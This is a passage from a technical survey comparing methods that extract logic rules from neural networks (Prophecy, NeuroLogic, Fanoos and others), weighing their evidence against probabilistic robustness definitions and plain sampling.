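For a stronger result, the tool can pass a rule to Marabou, a verifier. The tool computes the smallest box that contains all the training images covered by the rule, and another box that contains their neuron values. As in validity interval analysis, Marabou then searches for an exception, which here is an input in the first box, with neuron values in the second, that gives another digit a higher score. For the digit 5, Marabou excluded all nine other digits in 15 seconds. For the 2, it excluded the digits from 4 to 9 but ran out of time on 0, 1 and 3, and the whole process took 20 minutes. When a proof fails, the tool shrinks the boxes, if necessary to a single image whose class is already known.

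The proof therefore covers only the boxes, which may not contain every input that satisfies the rule. For example, the rule for 5 requires the score for 5 to be above 2,202.6 and the score for 9 to be at most 2,664, so its conditions alone would allow the score for 9 to be higher. The proof excludes this only inside the boxes.

Gopinath and colleagues also tried the tool on CLIP, a large model that matches images with captions. CLIP correctly distinguished cars from trucks in 98.12 percent of 5,173 images. They searched the 263,168 values in one layer for rules that separate the 97 errors from 400 of the correct answers. The rule for correct answers had a test precision of 67.0 percent, and the rule for errors had a test precision of 36.4 percent.

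They see potential in these rules, but the numbers are close to chance. The reported percentages imply that the test set contained 100 correct answers and 49 errors, so labelling every image "correct" would give a precision of 67.1 percent, and labelling every image "wrong" 32.9 percent. With so many values and only about 350 training images, a decision tree can easily find thresholds that separate the groups by coincidence.

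### Logic rules for whole classes

Geng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks*, aim to describe a whole classifier with their method, NeuroLogic. It builds a rule for each class from the neurons that matter most for that class:

1. In a chosen layer, find the neurons that are on for at least 95 percent of the inputs in the class, and discard any that other classes share.
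2. In the layer before, pick the neurons that contribute most to them on average. A neuron's contribution is its value multiplied by the weight of the connection.
3. Choose a threshold for each of these neurons. The best threshold has as many of the class's inputs as possible at or above it and as many of the other inputs as possible below it, with both counted as shares. "This neuron reaches its threshold" is then a hidden predicate, a condition that is either true or false.
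4. Record which combinations of true and false predicates occur among the inputs in the class. The class's rule joins these combinations with "or".

The smallest test used a network with 24 hidden neurons that identifies three species of iris from four measurements. After some merging, one of the rules was "if predicates 3, 10 and 11 are true, the flower is a setosa". Another species, versicolor, has no neurons of its own, so its rule requires certain predicates of the other two species to be false. The predicates are linear inequalities in the measurements. An optimisation program replaced these inequalities with ranges, which reduced the setosa rule to a single limit on petal length.

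The rules for a digit classifier with four layers of 256 neurons are much longer. Each class has about 18 predicates and an average of 1,636.5 combinations, even after Geng and colleagues removed those with fewer than three true predicates. An image receives an answer only if it matches exactly one class's rule. These rules were right for 89.38 percent of the test images, compared with 97.64 percent for the network. Replacing the hidden predicates with patterns of pixels, which are easier to interpret, reduced the accuracy to 83.44 percent. DeepRED, an older extraction method, crashed every time the researchers tried it on this network.

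They also applied NeuroLogic to ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier trained on the ImageNet collection. Here the predicates concern only the values that enter the output layer, with 15 predicates and an average of 236 combinations per class. The rules were 71.27 percent accurate, and the network was 76.13 percent accurate.

These accuracies only bound fidelity, because the rules and the network can be right about different images. On the digits, the two figures imply that the rules agree with the network on between 87.0 and 91.7 percent of the test images. For ResNet50, the same calculation gives 47 to 95 percent, if both accuracies refer to the same images.

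To make the ResNet50 predicates readable, Geng and colleagues find the region of an image where the corresponding neuron's feature map is most active. They then mask that region and check whether the predicate becomes false. A person compares these regions across several images and names them. One predicate corresponds to windows and doors in images of churches but to windscreens in images of garbage trucks, so a name may apply only within one class.

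With these names, one rule becomes "if there are a nose, ears and legs, the image shows an English springer" (a breed of dog). All 892 springer images meet its condition. A similar rule for garbage trucks requires tyres, a truck body and a truck head, and 779 of 904 garbage truck images meet that condition. These figures show how much of each class meets the condition, so they don't give the rules' confidence. ImageNet contains many other dog breeds with noses, ears and legs, and their images could also meet the springer rule's condition.

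### Adjusting the detail and the length

*Fanoos* (Bayani and Mitsch, 2020) lets the user adjust the level of detail, since no single level suits every reader. The user asks a question, such as when a robot steers left. The program divides the input space into boxes, computes sound bounds on the output for each, and keeps the boxes that might match. It then describes them with named conditions from a library, such as "the angle of the first pole is high", and reports what share of the matching volume each description covers. If the user wants a more or less abstract answer, the program changes the size of the boxes. If the user adds "usually" to the question, the program uses random sampling instead of sound bounds, so exceptions with no volume, such as the corner (1, −1) in the example network, don't affect the answer.

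Bayani and Mitsch tested the program on a seven-input controller that balances a double pendulum, and on a polynomial model of processor use, which isn't a neural network. In more than 130 simulated conversations, a request for less abstraction typically added two alternatives to the answer about the pendulum and seven to the answer about the processor. They didn't test whether people found the answers easier to understand.

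Another option is to shorten a list of rules after extraction. In *From MLPs to Logic*, Alsowail, Ho and Mackie (2026) begin like TREPAN, by training a decision tree on a network's answers. For a breast cancer classifier with 30 inputs, the tree gave 14 rules with an accuracy of 89 percent, compared with 94 percent for the network. Removing three rules raised the accuracy to 92 percent, and a final list of four rules was just as accurate. But a rule whose removal improves accuracy may have been correctly reproducing one of the network's mistakes. Pruning by accuracy can therefore lower fidelity, and the paper's fidelity measure would not detect this because it compares the network with the original tree.

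### The methods compared

The last column shows the scale of the networks in the examples and experiments.

| Method | Needs data? | Looks inside? | Guarantee | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, probabilistic rules | no, but needs independent inputs with known probabilities | yes, all layers | exact for threshold networks | up to three hidden neurons |
| Berthier and colleagues | yes | yes, several layers | none beyond the dataset | digit classifier, 227,688 parameters |
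| Prophecy | yes | yes, one layer at a time | optional proof within a box | CLIP; proofs for a small digit classifier |
| NeuroLogic | yes | yes, two neighbouring layers | none | ResNet50 |
| Fanoos | no, but needs input ranges and named conditions | yes, for sound answers | sound or statistical | pendulum controller with seven inputs |
| Alsowail and colleagues | yes | no | none | classifiers for medical tables |
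| Zhang and Wiklicky | needs an input distribution, estimated from images for the digits | in theory | none | digit classifier, 887,530 parameters |

Zhang and Wiklicky say explicitly that there is no guarantee, but they only partly answer the other questions. The digit experiment doesn't seem to test the layer-by-layer method, so the 887,530 parameters in its network are not evidence of how large a network that method can handle. In their worked examples of the layer-by-layer method, no layer has more than nine outputs.

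They also don't show how much data is needed to estimate the cell probabilities reliably. Without measurements on held-out images, there is no basis for ranking their rules against those from Prophecy or NeuroLogic.

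## What the rules can show about correctness and inner workings

Zhang and Wiklicky propose two uses for their analysis. It could show that most of the probability stays within a desired range as data passes through the network, and it could help people understand how the data changes from layer to layer. The first use concerns correctness, so it requires a statement of what the network should do.

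### Comparing extracted rules with required ones

Suppose a designer requires the example network to give a positive output whenever x1 is positive. With integer inputs, three sign cells meet this condition, and failures occur only in the one where x2 is negative. Its coverage is 9/49 and the confidence of "y > 0" there is 1/3, so the network breaks the requirement with probability 9/49 · 2/3 = 6/49, or about 12 percent. In general, the estimate is

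Σ p_j · (1 − c_j),

where the sum runs over the cells that meet the requirement's condition, p_j is the coverage of cell j, and c_j is the confidence of the required conclusion there.

The cells also show where the network fails. With real-valued inputs and 36 unit squares, the total probability of failure is 1/8. Of the 18 squares with positive x1, the network always breaks the requirement in three, breaks it half the time in three on the diagonal, and never breaks it in the other 12. A verifier would return only one counterexample, such as (1, −3).

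This works because the requirement's condition is made up of whole cells. The sign cells are too coarse to check "if x1 + x2 > 0, then y > 0", which the network always obeys. Half of the real inputs with mixed signs meet the condition and half give a positive output, but the table doesn't record that these are the same half. Treating the two as independent would give a failure probability of 1/8 instead of 0. Errors in the confidences can also create false conflicts, so a designer should run the network on some inputs from a suspicious cell before trying to repair anything.

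Often, nobody can write down the requirement. Mangal, Nori and Orso, in *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling*, point out that people use neural networks exactly when they have examples but no logical specification. No one can define "this image shows a 3" in terms of pixels, so it is hard to say whether a rule linking a bright top-left corner to the digit 3 reveals a fault. People can still specify partial requirements, such as fairness or robustness to small changes in the input.

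### The case for probabilistic correctness

A network is locally robust at an input if it gives the same answer for every other input within some distance δ. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, argue that this property is too strong for non-malicious settings, because a single, very unlikely input can break it, and too weak, because it covers only the surroundings of selected inputs. Global robustness requires local robustness at every input, and they expect most real networks to violate it. If the inputs form a connected region such as a square, only a classifier that always gives the same answer can be globally robust, because steps shorter than δ can connect any two inputs.

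They propose this requirement instead:

Pr( ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ k · ‖x′ − x‖, given that ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ ) ≥ 1 − ε.

Here x and x′ are two random inputs from the same distribution. Among pairs within a distance δ of each other, at most a share ε may have outputs that differ by more than k times the distance between the inputs. This is a rule about pairs of inputs with a confidence of at least 1 − ε. For the example network with k = 2, real inputs and a very small δ, the confidence is about 3/4, because the output is constant on half of the square and changes too fast in half of all directions on the other half.

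Mangal and colleagues give two reasons for stating correctness in this way. Real inputs follow some distribution, so failures on very rare inputs may be acceptable. Training is also random, so it is very unlikely to produce a network that behaves correctly on every input. The second reason explains why we should expect failures, but it doesn't make them acceptable.

The 2019 paper describes a checking algorithm that combines abstract interpretation with sampling, but it includes no experiments. The algorithm places two copies of the network side by side so that one analysis can cover pairs of inputs. It then works backwards to a set of polyhedra that contains every pair that breaks the requirement. Finally, it estimates the probability of a violation in each polyhedron by importance sampling, which draws more often from the region of interest and uses weights to correct for this.

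### Attackers, rare failures and changing inputs

An attacker doesn't draw inputs from the assumed distribution, and Mangal and colleagues explicitly limit their definition to settings without an attacker. In *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested an image classifier, ResNet18, on small colour photographs it had recognised correctly, after changing each pixel value by up to 16/255 of its range. The classifier remained correct 97.21 percent of the time when the changes were uniformly random, 76.29 percent when they came from a distribution trained to be harmful, and 0 percent under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that looks for a harmful change to each image.

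Wang and colleagues prove that the true values of these measures always come in this order, and that the second equals the worst case if any distribution is allowed. In these terms, an attacker puts all the probability on one bad input. Wang and colleagues intend their measure to complement the worst case rather than replace it.

However, their estimates are less cautious than the theory. Letting the changes depend on the image cannot make the worst distribution less harmful, so the estimate should not rise. In one comparison it rose from 73.25 to 84.17 percent, which means the search must have missed more harmful distributions.

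Zhao (2025) argues in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* that worst-case robustness matters for security, while in benign settings it is enough to keep the risk below an acceptable threshold. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) similarly argues for robustness to most changes, partly because training against the worst case can require arbitrarily many more examples.

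The evidence from training is mixed. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared training methods on 229 models. In most cases, training on worst-case examples improved both worst-case and probabilistic robustness more than methods designed for probabilistic robustness did, but it lowered accuracy on unchanged inputs. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) gives the most extreme examples less weight. In its simplest setting, two examples with losses of 1 and 3 get weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The paper reports consistent gains in probabilistic robustness. Zhao co-authored this paper, *PRBench* and the paper by Wang and colleagues, so these papers are not independent support for the probabilistic view.

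Even without an attacker, a small probability of failure can be too large. A controller that makes ten decisions per second makes 864,000 a day, so a failure probability of one in a million means almost one failure a day on average. ε also does not distinguish harmless failures from fatal ones. Multiplying each cell's term in the sum above by the severity of a failure there would correct this, if someone can estimate the severity.

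Zhao adds that safety is a property of the whole system, in which a backup might catch the network's mistakes. The assumed distribution should match the system's operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in use. Converting a network's failure probability into one for the whole system remains an open problem.

The operational profile can also change. Suppose the example network always receives the input (1, −0.99). Its output is 0.02, so the rule "y > 0" has a confidence of 1. If the input shifts by only 0.02, to (1, −1.01), the output and the confidence both fall to 0. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes the general point that a small shift can change the failure rate completely. Ruling this out requires a limit on how sharply errors can change with the input, and an assumption that the right answer for each input stays the same.

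If no input becomes more than ten times as likely as before, the probability of failure can rise at most tenfold. If only the cells' probabilities change, while the distribution within each cell stays the same, the old confidences remain valid and we can recalculate the total using the new cell probabilities.

### Compared with random sampling

Zhang and Wiklicky motivate their method by the impossibility of testing every input. But estimating a probability doesn't require every input. According to Hoeffding's inequality, if we run the network on n independent random inputs, the observed share of successes differs from the true probability by t or more with a chance of at most

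2e^(−2nt²).

For an error of 0.01 and a 5 percent chance of exceeding it, n = ln(40)/0.0002, or about 18,400. This number doesn't depend on the number of pixels or the size of the network. The same sample can also be used for many rules. If the rules are fixed in advance, 47,300 inputs are enough to estimate all 320 single-block probabilities in the digit experiment within 0.01, with 95 percent confidence for all of them together.

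Estimating a rule's confidence takes more inputs, because only those that meet its condition count. If the coverage is 1 percent and we can't sample from the condition directly, we need about 1.8 million inputs. They must also come from the right distribution, which for digits means real images. With 10,000 images not used in training, the error is at most about 0.014.

A grid can do better than sampling when there are very few inputs. For the example network, evaluating the centre of each square in a 50 by 50 grid takes 2,500 runs and gives the probability of a positive output with an error of exactly 0.01. With three inputs, an equally fine grid would need 125,000 runs. The grids paper does not compare its method with sampling.

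Abstraction could still offer a reusable summary, because the same matrix applies to the new cell probabilities when the input distribution changes. But one can also store the sampled runs and reweight them, or fill the matrix with sampled frequencies, as Berthier and colleagues did. Sampling also covers the hidden layers, because every run produces their values. Prophecy searches for rules in such values.

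If retraining changes only the last layer, the matrices for the earlier layers remain valid and can be composed with a new matrix for the last layer. Rerunning only the last layer on stored copies of its inputs also avoids recomputing the earlier layers, without the error from abstracting each layer separately.

Plain sampling is unreliable for finding rare failures. If a network fails with probability ε, the probability that N random inputs include no failures is (1 − ε)^N. For a failure rate of one in a million and 18,400 inputs, that probability is 98 percent. Mangal and colleagues' second hypothesis is that symbolic analysis should reduce the number of samples needed.

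Suppose a sound analysis proves that all these failures lie in a region with a probability of one in 10,000. Then 1 percent of the inputs in that region fail, and 18,400 samples from it find about 184 failures. Plain sampling would need about 184 million runs to find as many. This works only if the analysis can safely rule out failures in the rest of the space, which Zhang and Wiklicky's estimates can't do. With many inputs, even a sound analysis may leave most of the space undecided.

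Several methods in Zhao's survey find rare failures without abstraction. They use multi-level splitting, which first looks for inputs that come fairly close to failing, then searches near those for closer ones, and so on. This can break a one-in-a-million event into six steps, each with a probability of about 1/10.

The Alignment Research Center wants to estimate such probabilities from a network's learned algorithm, without having to see a failure first (*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*). Its paper *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* compares methods for estimating how often a language model produces a particular rare token (a word or part of a word). Importance sampling worked best, and extrapolating from the distribution of the model's internal values also did better than plain sampling.

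The best evidence that analysing the weights can beat sampling comes from *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, whose method estimates the average output more accurately than sampling for the same amount of computation. The paper conjectures that some analysis of this kind can match any estimation method, provided that it also has information about how training selected the weights. But the experiments used random, untrained networks, and the announcement, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, calls the result an early step towards doing the same for any trained network. Since the method uses neither cells nor rules, its success doesn't show that f# would beat sampling too.

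### Reading the layers as rules

The rules that help explain a network's inner workings are those that lead from the states of one layer to the states of the next. In the example network with integer inputs, inputs with mixed signs make the hidden neurons positive with a confidence of 1/3, and positive hidden neurons always give a positive output.

We can trace a single decision by running the network and noting which cells the input passes through. The input (2, −1) starts in a cell with mixed signs, makes both hidden neurons positive and gives a positive output. The confidences show that only the first step had more than one possible result, so the first layer determines the outcome.

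Zhang and Wiklicky suggest using the layers for sensitivity analysis but give no example. One version would move some probability between input cells and observe the effect. Moving a probability of 0.1 from "both negative" to "both positive" raises the probability of a positive output by 0.1, while moving it to mixed signs raises that probability by only 0.033. This measures sensitivity to how often each kind of input occurs, which can differ from sensitivity to a change in a particular input. For example, changing the input from (2, −1) to (1, −1) lowers the output from 2 to 0, but the table doesn't show this difference because both inputs are in the same cell.

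### Rules that fit without explaining

A rule can also describe a network's behaviour perfectly and still be wrong about its cause. In the example network, the rule "if h1 is zero, then y is zero" has a confidence of 1. Yet if we force h1 to be zero, y remains positive whenever h2 is positive. The rule holds only because h1 and h2 are copies of each other.

We can change the output neuron so that it ignores h1 and counts h2 twice. The network still gives the same output for every input, and every rule about h1 and the output keeps its confidence, although h1 no longer affects the output.

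A table computed from the weights can reveal this if it has a separate cell for each combination of hidden states. In the original network, the column for "h1 zero, h2 positive" gives a positive output with a confidence of 1. A table of frequencies from real inputs has no data for that column, because the combination never occurs. Working from the weights has this advantage, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of neurons. For one suspicious neuron, it is easier to change its value and run the rest of the network.

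Averages can hide mechanisms that work in opposite directions. Consider a different network, with the output

y = ReLU(|x1 + x2| − |x1 − x2|).

A network with four hidden ReLU neurons can compute y = |x1 + x2| − |x1 − x2|, because |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). The output is positive exactly when x1 and x2 have the same sign, so a positive x1 leads to a positive output when x2 is positive and prevents one when x2 is negative. Under the uniform distribution, the rules "if x1 > 0, then y > 0" and "if x1 < 0, then y > 0" both have a confidence of 1/2, which makes x1 look irrelevant.

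A rule about a single hidden neuron can also miss that neuron's effect on the output. The neuron ReLU(x1 + x2) contributes directly to the output, but the output is positive half the time whether this neuron is on or off. Cells that record the signs of both inputs would show the pattern. In a large network, though, someone would first have to know which quantities to combine.

The cells may not correspond to anything a person would recognise, either. Suppose two neurons compute x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, and the concept is "x1 is positive". Together the neurons determine x1 exactly, but "the first neuron is positive" predicts the concept with a confidence of only 3/4. The concept's boundary is a diagonal line in the space of the two neurons, so cells based on one neuron at a time cut across it.

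Geng and colleagues linked one ResNet50 predicate, a threshold on a single neuron, to church windows and doors but also to truck windscreens. This suggests that one neuron in a trained network can have several meanings. The example doesn't prove that the meanings are unrelated, though, because all of these objects could be called "glass" or "openings".

An accurate estimate of a network's behaviour may not explain that behaviour to a person. The Alignment Research Center judges an explanation by how accurately it predicts, with a given amount of computation, a quantity such as the network's average loss. In *Competing with sampling*, it accepts that such an explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. A very fine table of cells could likewise give accurate probabilities but contain far too many rules to read. Small networks can also be hard to explain.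 *AlgZoo*, from the same organisation, is a collection of models with fewer than 1,500 parameters each. The center's researchers believe they more or less fully understand the smallest ones, which have up to 32 parameters, but a model with 432 parameters remains unexplained.
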